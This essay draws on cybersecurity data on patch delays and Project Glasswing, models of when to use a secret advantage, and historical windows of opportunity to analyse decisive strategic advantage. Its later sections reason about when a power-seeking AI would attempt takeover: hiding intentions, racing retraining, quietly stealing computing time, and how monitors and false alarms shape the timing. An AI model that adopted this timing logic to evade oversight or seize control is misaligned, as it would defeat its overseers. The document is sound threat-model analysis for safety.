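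*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains that the security company Qualys counts each flaw on each computer as a separate case. In 2025, 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA added the flaw to its catalogue, up from 27% the year before.

Organisations had fixed about 12% of the 2025 cases before CISA listed the flaws. Over the next four weeks, the share still open fell from 88% to 35%, a half-life of about three weeks. It then levels off at about 9%, or roughly 47 million cases, whereas a continued decline at the earlier pace would leave less than 1% open after five months. Some of the remaining cases are on computers that their owners have forgotten, need to keep running or can't update because the manufacturer no longer supplies fixes.

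Verizon applies a stricter standard in its annual study of data breaches. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier. A company that updates 990 of its 1,000 affected computers within a week has closed 99% of the cases by Qualys's method. But it hasn't completely fixed the flaw, and an intruder may need only one of the ten computers that remain.

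In 2025, defenders took a median of nine days to close a flaw once they had detected it on a computer, the same as before. But the number of cases they had to fix rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years.

Abbasi argues that organisations can't fix flaws much faster while people have to review and approve each change, and that they should automate the work. Qualys sells products for automating it, so the company has an interest in that conclusion, but the growing backlog supports it. These data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

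### WannaCry and NotPetya

The two most famous cyber attacks of 2017 used a flaw for which Microsoft had already released a fix on 14 March. A month after the fix, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the National Security Agency's method of exploiting the flaw.

On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, a malicious program called WannaCry began to spread by itself between computers. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

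NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the fix was released. Western governments blamed the Russian military. The attack was aimed at Ukraine but spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. If organisations had installed the fix at the pace Moody's found in 2026, more than half would have been exposed to WannaCry and a little under half to NotPetya.

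Defenders contained WannaCry much faster than they repaired the flaw it exploited. Within hours, a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that turned out to work as an off switch. But in August 2018, nearly 17 months after Microsoft released the fix, a variant of WannaCry stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

NotPetya had other ways of spreading inside a network, so one computer without the fix could infect others that had it. A company that had updated almost all its computers could still suffer badly.

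The National Security Agency lost its advantage from EternalBlue when the exploit became public in 2017, and other attackers then used it to do most of the public damage. Bilge and Dumitraș had already seen this pattern in 2012, when they found that the number of attacks using a flaw could grow 100,000-fold after disclosure.

### Project Glasswing

AI can now find flaws in open-source software much faster than its maintainers, who are often volunteers, can fix them. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws. Anthropic also searches for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

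Sources disagree about how many of these flaws maintainers have fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes how Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck critically reviewed Anthropic's public ledger. Garrity counted 217 fixed flaws and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so maintainers had fixed about 4%. But Anthropic (2026) reports that they had fixed 629 of 5,087 flaws, or 12%, by the same date.

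The ledger probably lags behind the total because Anthropic withholds each flaw's details for a set period, as its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) had already found a similar gap in September and suspected that the ledger was poorly checked. The May figures below come from a copy of Anthropic's statement posted by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project.

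| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Fixed, by Anthropic's total | Fixed, by the public ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | Not available |
| Early September | About 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The recent trend depends heavily on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticises the project for adding only 15 fixes in two months. Maintainers fixed 208 flaws in that time, according to Anthropic's total.

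Maintainers are still falling behind. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace they would need nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic stopped sending reports.

That projection is probably too pessimistic. More than half of the reports seem to have gone out after early September, so maintainers had little time to deal with them. Some reports also don't describe real flaws, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still to assess.

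The real flaws are also not all urgent. Claude rated 91.5% of one group of flaws as critical or high severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. VulnCheck has linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them.

Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed when the maintainers release a fix, but users still have to install it. Many of the possible flaws Claude found haven't been reported to maintainers yet. By November, outside security firms had reviewed about 6,400 of the 38,000, and Anthropic says this human review is the bottleneck.

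Other people can find a flaw while it is in the queue. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had already fixed before Anthropic reported them. These fixes support VulnCheck's claim that other people are finding the same flaws, but they are too few to show that zero-days now stay secret for much less time than in RAND's study. VulnCheck also cites the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates, but Anthropic uses that label when a flaw matches another of its own findings, so the duplicates don't support the claim.

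Large companies seem to be coping better. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public ledger excludes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software. Anthropic reported in a progress update that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many fixes as usual. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

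These companies employ engineers and control the software they are fixing. But none of the figures shows how long a typical fix took or how quickly customers installed it.

Anthropic plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. That would give volunteer maintainers less time to write a fix than most organisations take to install one.

### Why HAWK took only a day

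HAWK was an experimental scheme for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, and the American standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard. Mythos Preview worked with one researcher for a week to develop an attack that roughly halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

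They had helped Anthropic check the attack before that, so their response took longer than a day. They also didn't have to repair anything, because nobody relied on HAWK and they could abandon it. Anthropic noted that no software in use would have to change.

Abandoning a scheme that people do rely on takes much longer. In 2005 a team led by Wang Xiaoyun showed that SHA-1, a widely used method of making short fingerprints of files, was weaker than its designers intended. In 2017 other researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, which should have been practically impossible. NIST wants the American government to stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after the first warning.

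Quantum computers pose a similar problem for much of today's cryptography. Mattsson (2026), in *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*, expects NIST to publish final standards for the group of candidate signature schemes that includes HAWK around 2030. He thinks that would be too late to replace vulnerable cryptography in long-lived devices by 2035. These are planned changes, and organisations would presumably move faster if attackers were already breaking into their systems.

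Besides the difference in deployment, HAWK's designers had one flaw to assess and could decide what to do themselves, while in Glasswing, Anthropic sent thousands of reports of varying quality to 680 open-source projects. EternalBlue is a fairer comparison with HAWK because it was also a single, well-understood flaw, and it stayed open on many computers long after Microsoft released the fix.

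## When to use an advantage that will fade

Using a secret software flaw risks revealing it, but if the owner saves it for a more important target, somebody else may find and publish it first. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, pointed out that spies, double agents, broken codes and new weapons all present the same choice. The owner has to decide which occasions justify the risk of giving the secret away.

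During the Second World War, the British controlled German spies who had changed sides. For years these double agents sent the Germans mostly true but unimportant information, which preserved their credibility for the deception about the 1944 landings in France.

Axelrod illustrated the problem with a die game in which waiting for a good roll costs money. A player who accepts any roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher wins the most, $8.25 on average, while holding out for a six loses $3. These averages leave out the player's dislike of risk and the possibility of running out of money before a good roll comes.

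### A model of when to strike

Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), apply the idea to hacking. Each year the attacker knows how much is at stake now, but knows only the odds of various stakes in later years. The attacker sets a threshold and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it. The model has these quantities:

- V is the total value of the resource to its owner, including possible later uses.
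- s is the current stakes, and T is the threshold.
- Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year.
- G(T) is the average gain from one use, given that threshold.
- S is stealth, the chance that the resource still works next year if the attacker uses it now.
- P is persistence, the chance that it still works next year if the attacker doesn't use it.
- w is the discount rate. At 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today.

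The value of the resource is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV.

The first half covers years in which the attacker strikes, gains G(T) and may keep the resource. The second half covers years in which the attacker waits. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

Using the resource lowers its chance of surviving the year from P to S, which reduces its future value to the attacker by w(P − S)V. The attacker should use it when the current stakes are higher than this loss.

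In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence. The table gives the resource's value under each policy.

| Lowest stakes at which the attacker strikes | Persistence 0.1 | Persistence 0.8 | Persistence 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3.66** | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 3 | 3.19 | **5.77** | 7.50 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 5.43 | **7.69** |
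| 5 | 1.98 | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 2.94 | 5.71 |

At a persistence of 1.0, an unused resource never expires, and the best policy is to wait for a four or higher. Half of all rolls qualify and their average is 5, so the top of the formula is 0.5 × 5, or 2.5. The bottom is (1 − 0.9) + 0.5 × 0.9 × (1.0 − 0.5), or 0.325, and 2.5 ÷ 0.325 is 7.69. Using the resource reduces future value by 0.9 × 0.5 × 7.69, or about 3.5, so it is worth using on a four but not on a three.

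If persistence is 0.1, the resource will probably be useless next year whether or not the attacker uses it now. Striking now gives up less than 0.2 in future value, so it is worthwhile at any stakes.

Too much patience can be a worse mistake than too little. An attacker who waits for a six when persistence is 0.1 gives up 70% of the resource's value, while one who strikes whatever the stakes when persistence is 1.0 gives up only 17%.

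Higher stealth lowers the threshold, because an attacker who can probably strike again has less reason to save the resource. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold is 3 when stealth is 0.4 or less, 2 when it is 0.5 or 0.6, and 1 when it is 0.7 or more.

The threshold also depends on how uneven the stakes are. If the six possible rolls give stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an attacker with a persistence of 1.0 and a stealth of 0.5 should wait for stakes of at least 16. The resource is then worth 32, compared with about 19 if the attacker strikes every year. A criminal who steals credit card numbers faces much the same stakes every year, so has no such reason to wait.

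Quiet years therefore tell defenders little about their safety. Attackers with a durable resource may be saving it for a crisis.

### Stuxnet and Saudi Aramco

Stuxnet, which many experts attribute to the United States and Israel, disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It damaged them gradually by briefly changing their speed, and it made the control panel show normal readings. It went undetected for 17 months.

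Axelrod and Iliev think Stuxnet had low persistence, because it relied on four zero-days and would have become less useful if defenders had fixed any of them. It had good stealth, and the stakes were high because delaying Iran's nuclear programme was worth much more before Iran could build a weapon than afterwards. All three factors favoured using it early.

RAND's later estimates suggest that a typical zero-day has about an 85% chance of staying secret for another year. If a weapon needs four zero-days and they leak independently, its persistence is about 0.5, which is low enough to favour early use in the die example.

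The 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco was much less stealthy. It reached 30,000 workstations but not the isolated networks that ran critical equipment. The company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Mistakes in the program suggested haste. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the attack to Iran and suggest that its leaders wanted to show quickly that they weren't passive after Stuxnet. If so, the stakes were high enough to justify using a weapon that would work only once.

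The model fits both attacks, but it could fit almost any timing, because an early attack can reflect low persistence, high stealth or high stakes. Outsiders usually have to guess all three. Axelrod and Iliev's one clear criticism of an attacker's timing now looks weaker. They argued that China wasted its control of rare-earth exports by cutting off Japan in 2010 over a detained fishing captain, because importers would then find other suppliers. But importers remained so dependent that China could put heavy pressure on the United States with new export restrictions in 2025.

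Paulson and Griffin object in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that the threshold is "immeasurable" and the stakes are too vague to be useful, since politicians tend to treat every dispute as important. They also object that tomorrow's stakes usually depend on today's, whereas each roll of the die is independent of the last. Finally, the model leaves out the harm an attacker suffers after discovery. For example, the United States' relations with Germany suffered after reports that American intelligence had tapped Chancellor Merkel's phone.

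Their own model replaces the stakes with gains that can change over time, and subtracts losses after discovery. They prove that if gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should strike either immediately or never. If gains vary unpredictably, the best time to strike can be later.

The objections are reasonable, but the new model doesn't solve the measurement problem, because Paulson and Griffin still have to choose numbers for persistence, stealth, gains and losses. For Stuxnet they choose a persistence of 0.2 and a stealth of 0.8, which would make the weapon four times as likely to survive a year if the attacker used it as if the attacker didn't. In their simulations with varying gains, they also pick the best date after seeing how the gains turned out, which a real attacker couldn't do. Both models are more useful for showing which considerations matter than for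 choosing a date.

### Do states act before a window closes?

In international relations, a window is a period when one side is about to lose strength relative to another. It starts when that side gains its advantage, whether or not the side uses it. A state facing such a decline has a motive for preventive war, which means fighting now to avoid fighting later on worse terms.

In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow doubted that states usually act on this motive. Germany's behaviour before the First World War gives his view some support. Germany stayed at peace in 1905, when its rival Russia was losing a war to Japan, and went to war in 1914, when Russia was much stronger.

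In *Causes of War*, Van Evera gives windows a larger role and argues that they contributed to nine major wars since 1756. Some of these windows existed only in leaders' minds. He thinks large windows are rare but governments often exaggerate them.

Japan in 1941 is one of his strongest cases. Its navy was briefly superior in the Pacific, but American shipbuilding would soon end that superiority. In July the United States stopped selling it oil, and Japan had enough for two years at most. In September Admiral Osami Nagano, the naval chief of staff, argued that Japan had a chance of winning now but was getting weaker while its enemies grew stronger. The leaders set themselves a deadline of about a month. In that rush, their main policy group apparently never seriously discussed whether Japan could win.

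The United States behaved differently in the early 1950s. It more than tripled its defence spending between 1950 and 1954, which gave it a large but temporary lead over the Soviet Union. American policy became more aggressive, and in 1953 President Eisenhower briefly wondered whether the country had a duty to start a war at the best moment. But it didn't start one, just as it hadn't used its earlier nuclear monopoly. Van Evera explains that American leaders expected the Soviet Union to catch up but not to pull ahead, and thought a war would be very destructive.

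These cases show that leaders think about closing windows. They don't show how often windows cause wars. Van Evera didn't test whether wars are more common when windows are larger, because collecting the data would have taken an enormous effort. Some of his evidence is what leaders told their colleagues, and a leader who already wants a war has good reason to say that time is running out.

### Whether a power-seeking AI can afford to wait

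An AI that wanted to take control from people would also have to decide when to try. In a common scenario, it hides its intentions until it is almost certain to win. But if it waits, it could lose the opportunity. Further training might change its goals, developers might improve their defences, or a newer model might replace it. A company could also drop the model for reasons unrelated to its behaviour.

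People might not care if training replaced one strange goal with another, but no AI would then be pursuing the first goal. An AI whose goal was unlikely to survive further training could therefore try to take over before it was ready. The first AI capable of a serious attempt might still be worse than people at many tasks, so its attempt might be clumsier than one by an AI that could wait for the best moment.

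Growing capability gives the AI a reason to wait. Suppose its chance of a successful takeover is 10% now and would rise to 70% over four years. But each year it waits, it may lose the opportunity to try. The last three columns give its overall chance of success, accounting for that risk.

| Years of waiting | Chance of success if it can still try | Persistence 0.4 | Persistence 0.6 | Persistence 0.9 |
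|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | **10%** | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 12% | 18% |
| 2 | 40% | 6% | **14%** | 32% |
| 3 | 60% | 4% | 13% | 44% |
| 4 | 70% | 2% | 9% | **46%** |

Waiting another year is worthwhile if persistence multiplied by the factor by which the chance of success grows is more than 1. If the chance of success doubles, persistence has to be above 0.5. In this invented example, frequent retraining and replacement would make the attempt happen years earlier but reduce the chance of takeover from 46% to 10%.

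It is hard to judge how long an AI's goals will last. If an AI performs well in training whatever its goals are, training does little to change them, but also little to preserve them. The AI might learn to protect its goals by influencing its own training, but this would remove much of the urgency to attempt a takeover only if it learned to do so before it could attempt one. It would also have less to lose from being replaced if it expected its successor to have similar goals.

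An AI might also do better by bargaining or working within the rules. The table covers only the timing of a takeover attempt, on the assumption that the AI will eventually make one.

#### When an attempt would be rational

In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes what an AI would need to seek power in this way. It would have to make plans, follow them consistently and understand its situation well enough to see routes to power. It would also have to care about what happens in the world over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. Many useful tasks don't require such long-term aims.

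Even an AI like that needs a reason to prefer breaking the rules. Carlsmith compares the AI's best option for seizing power with its best alternative. The comparison depends on the AI's chance of success, how much it values success, how bad failure would be and how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, failure at 0 and its best peaceful alternative at 60, and has no objection to the methods a takeover would require. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it expects retraining to erase its goals, the peaceful alternative might be worth only 5 to it, and a 10% chance would be enough. The prospect of retraining can therefore encourage an early attempt, both by reducing what the AI gains from waiting and by making cooperation less attractive.

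Developers can influence the other parts of the comparison too. Better monitoring lowers the chance of success, and an AI that strongly objects to deception may reject plans that require it. Carlsmith thinks researchers have focused too much on making AI perfectly trustworthy or completely unable to rebel, when a combination of partial measures might be enough.

These details matter much less if the AI has a decisive strategic advantage and can win easily in many ways. It has little reason to fear failure and can probably find a method it doesn't object to, so even a mild preference for control could be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith finds such an advantage plausible if AI improves very quickly, but far from certain, because the first superintelligent AI would probably share the world with many slightly weaker ones.

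### Where the model fits AI badly

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an attacker can use the same resource repeatedly. An AI might get only one attempt at takeover, because it wouldn't need another after succeeding and people would probably shut it down after a failure. A single attempt corresponds to a stealth of zero. In the die example with a persistence of 1.0, reducing stealth from 0.5 to zero raises the best threshold from 4 to 5 and lowers the resource's value from 7.69 to 4.58.

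The model also gives the attacker a gain every time it strikes. If a takeover failed, the AI could lose everything it might have achieved by cooperating, so it is particularly important here that Paulson and Griffin include losses.

Axelrod also assumed that the stakes didn't depend on the player's choices. But an AI could improve its own chances while it waited by gaining computing power or persuading people to trust it, though these preparations might expose it.

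Some of that preparation could have high stealth even if an open takeover attempt had none. If an AI could steal small amounts of computing time with little risk of being noticed, the model implies that it should do so early and often. The AI could therefore steal repeatedly while waiting to attempt a takeover, which would give people chances to catch it beforehand.

The model has only one attacker, but several AIs might be considering takeover at once. If one tried and failed, people would probably restrict the others, much as Stuxnet's discovery alerted the owners of industrial equipment elsewhere. So an AI that expected another to try first would have less reason to wait.

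The model also doesn't cover an AI that reasons badly about its own future. An AI capable enough to have a real chance of takeover would presumably understand the world well, but it might still misjudge how training would change it, or act when it would have done better to wait. Japan's leaders in 1941 were capable, but they made a reckless decision under a deadline.

### When each side fears the other will strike first

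People can also act first, by shutting down or restricting an AI they distrust. Window theory predicts that they will have a motive to do so, because they are the declining side if AI keeps getting stronger. It also predicts that the AI will have a motive to seem harmless until it is stronger. Van Evera describes how Hitler repeatedly promised peace in the early 1930s, while Germany was still too weak to risk war with Britain and France.

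An individual AI about to become obsolete is in the opposite position, because it is growing weaker relative to newer models even while AI as a whole grows stronger.

A fading advantage also makes agreements harder to reach, because the side losing its advantage may doubt that the other will keep its promises once it no longer has to. People might doubt an AI's promise to cooperate after it becomes more powerful, and an AI might doubt a company's promise to preserve it after a better model arrives.

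The economist Thomas Schelling asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether fear alone could start a fight that neither side wanted. In a later version, published in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), a homeowner with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other will, or fears that the other fears him.

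Schelling first supposes that both sides calculate calmly. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and simultaneous attacks are worth 0 to both. Each side may also attack by mistake or irrationally, and both know how likely this is.

If each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking first is worth 0.4, so neither chooses to attack. With these payoffs, both sides choose to attack only if one side's chance of an irrational attack exceeds 50%. Below that threshold, their fears about each other's fears don't make an attack more likely.

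If both sides rely on imperfect warnings, each side's fear can increase the other's. As one side becomes more worried, it may respond to weaker signs of an attack, which makes it more likely to attack after a false alarm. The other side then has more to fear and may start responding to weaker signs too.

Wars seldom begin because one side thinks the other is about to attack. Van Evera cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who classified only three of 67 wars since 1815 as pre-emptive in this sense. Van Evera would count a few more, but agrees that mutual fear of surprise attack is rare.

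The problem could be more serious with AI if its monitors raised many false alarms and developers responded by deleting models. A harmless AI might then have reason to resist, and its resistance would look like the rebellion developers feared. But shutting down a harmless AI does people far less harm than starting a war by mistake, so they have less reason to tolerate the risk of waiting than Schelling's two sides do.

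Schelling's remedy is for each side to limit its own ability to surprise the other. In his example, if either side's surprise attack would work only half the time, peace holds until the chance of an irrational attack reaches 75%. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. An AI that wanted people to trust it would have a similar reason to help them monitor it.

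## When a short advantage is enough to win for good

Even an attacker who strikes at the best possible moment can make a temporary advantage permanent only by locking it in before defenders adapt. The lock-in time must therefore be shorter than the adaptation lag, with both measured from first use.

To take invented numbers, suppose defenders need five weeks on average to field a countermeasure, and the attacker needs one week on average to make its gains irreversible. Luck makes both times vary. The simplest assumption is that they follow exponential distributions, which means that a side that hasn't finished yet always has the same chance of finishing in the next day, however long it has been trying. The attacker's chance of finishing first is then

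mean adaptation lag ÷ (mean adaptation lag + mean lock-in time).

If defenders take five weeks on average to recover and the attacker takes one week on average to lock in the advantage, the attacker's chance of success is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. If lock-in takes a year on average, the chance falls to 5 ÷ 57, or 9%. If defenders recovered in three days on average, the length of the shock in Dupuy's model, an attacker who needed a week would succeed only 30% of the time.

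The exponential assumption overstates a slow attacker's chance of finishing early. It gives an attacker who needs a year on average about a 2% chance of finishing in the first week, although nobody can conquer a continent or build a factory that quickly. Real work also comes in stages. The last column below keeps the same overall averages but assumes each side must complete four stages in a row, each taking an exponentially distributed time with the same average.

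| Average lock-in time | Attacker's chance, simple formula | Attacker's chance, four stages each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 83% | 98% |
| 5 weeks | 50% | 50% |
| 13 weeks | 28% | 10% |
| 52 weeks | 9% | 0.2% |

Both columns treat the two times as independent. In a real conflict, a frightening attack can make defenders hurry, and a destructive one can ruin the armies and factories they need to adapt. The calculation also gives the attacker only one advantage. An attacker who can replace each advantage once it is countered, as drone makers do in Ukraine, gets more chances. With three unrelated advantages in a row, the simple formula's result rises from 9% to 24%.

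### France in 1940

German tanks crossed the river Meuse on 13 May 1940 and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the best French and British armies in Belgium. The offensive was only ten days old, but it had already done damage that France couldn't repair. The French took about four weeks to find a better way of defending, which was to hold separate strongpoints. By then they had only about 65 divisions left to cover the whole front against more than a hundred German ones.

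The German plan could easily have failed. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that Allied generals were sending large numbers of troops into the Low Countries. If they had understood the plan sooner and sent those troops towards the Ardennes, they could have surrounded the attackers. Weisiger argues that an AI in such a situation might find the best gamble available but could still lose.

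Germany's victory also lasted only four years. Britain and its later allies drove the Germans out in 1944, so Germany had secured its gains against France but not against everyone who might come to France's aid. An AI takeover has to succeed against humanity as a whole, so an AI that overwhelmed one country in ten days would still have to defeat the rest of the world.

### The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

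*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might stand as little chance as the Aztecs did against the conquistadors. The Spanish conquests were slow. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, that November. The next summer the Aztecs drove him out and killed hundreds of his men.

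The Aztecs learned to duck and zigzag under gunfire, trap Spanish boats with stakes in the lake, and fix captured swords to poles to use against horses. Tenochtitlan still fell in August 1521. Smallpox had killed many of its people, including the emperor Cuitláhuac, and tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other hostile cities fought beside fewer than a thousand Spaniards.

In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in Peru. Atahualpa had just won a civil war that broke out after an epidemic, probably smallpox, killed an earlier emperor. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had put on the throne, rebelled and besieged them in Cusco. By then his commanders had learned to fight cavalry. They dug pits, rolled boulders onto Spanish columns in narrow gorges and destroyed several relief expeditions.

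The Inca had adapted in about three and a half years, but that wasn't enough to defeat the Spanish, who had thousands of local allies and could bring more men by sea from other colonies. The Spanish broke the siege, although an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

In both conquests, the victims adapted before the Spanish had finished, but by then the Spanish no longer depended on surprise. They had used the early shock to take hostages, win allies and secure ports, which remained valuable after the victims had learned to fight cavalry. An attacker can therefore lock in a victory well before the fighting ends if it uses a temporary advantage to gain lasting ones.

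It is hard to say how much credit the Spaniards deserve. Gardiner writes in *The Aztec Empire* that they recast the conquest as a just war and infantilised the native population in their letters and memoirs, so these sources probably understate what the allies did. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's work, one reader called the conquests an example of decisive strategic advantage because a few hundred men had defeated millions, twice. Others replied that disease and local rebels accounted for much of the Spaniards' success.

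Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, answered that an AI would have help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he added the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean without help from epidemics. But ports are much easier to take than empires, and Kokotajlo cautioned that such cases don't prove anything about AI.

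### Why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months, from July 1945 until the Soviet test in August 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes how Americans discussed building up the arsenal and then threatening to use it, or using it, to secure lasting dominance. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured something of this kind. In 1946 the US government instead offered to put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

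The American nuclear monopoly may not have been decisive. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and its bombers would have had to get past Soviet air defences. As one of KatjaGrace's readers pointed out, the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Losing several cities might not have defeated it, and its army could have overrun Western Europe in response.

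American leaders were also reluctant to launch a pre-emptive strike. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and nuclear deterrence at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that the leaders didn't think the public would tolerate one, and didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that some senior officers argued for preventive war, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise. Eisenhower objected to the number of people such a war would kill: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

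American leaders also thought they had more time, because in the summer of 1949 their intelligence agencies still thought a Soviet bomb was probably years away. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, some senior officials refused to believe that the US nuclear monopoly was over even after aircraft with paper filters had collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test. The institute expects a rival's breakthrough in AI to be harder to detect.

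One case can't settle whether a stronger advantage would have led to domination. It might well have if the United States held back mainly because it had too few bombs, but it might not have if the main reason was reluctance to kill millions of people.

### Could one AI project get far enough ahead?

Bostrom's argument for a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far one project can get ahead of the next. He found that the second country took between one month and five years to catch up on six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important, including the atomic bomb and the satellite. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks, the leading project would probably finish before any rival had started, whereas several projects would advance together if the change took decades.

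If AI improves at a moderate speed, a modest lead could still be enough. Bostrom imagines that going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes twelve months and that the leader starts six months before its closest rival. Progress is fairly slow for nine months, until the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and then very fast for three. The leader has a superintelligent AI in month 12, three months before the rival's fast phase begins, and could use that time to disable the rival's project.

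Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness (2024) states more confidently that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed in the 2014 discussion that very fast progress could have this result, particularly if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such fast progress, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

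#### Kokotajlo's argument and its mistake

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that a single project could become able to take over even if AI progress was gradual. Kokotajlo started from Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a project would gain this ability in such a world.

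He reasoned that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. The Germany of 1939 would probably have defeated every country of 1910 combined. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should have the same effect, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. A project could preserve its lead by using everyone's published ideas while keeping its own secret. Spies and leaks would threaten the lead, but they depend on people, so they wouldn't speed up as much as research.

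In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo judged the argument wrong because it was based on confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. If faster progress lets the rival gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 secrets keep the leader less than four months ahead. The leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

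Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating on a slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind stands for public research. When progress speeds up, a shorter lead is enough, but a project's existing lead also shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead while progress speeds up would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

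He kept the rest of the argument, including the claim that the necessary lead gets shorter. He still thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely with AI than in the past, because leaks and spying might not keep up with research. A single company that did 30% of the important research itself might get far enough ahead, since it would depend less on ideas its rivals could also use.

#### Small leads and growing leads

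*Against racing to AGI* gives another reason to doubt that being first is enough. If AI improves through many small steps, an AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. Rivals can also catch up by training their own models on the leader's answers or by stealing its model. The paper put AI companies' security at two or three on a scale of one to five, where five would keep out the best-equipped states. Rivals who feared domination might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

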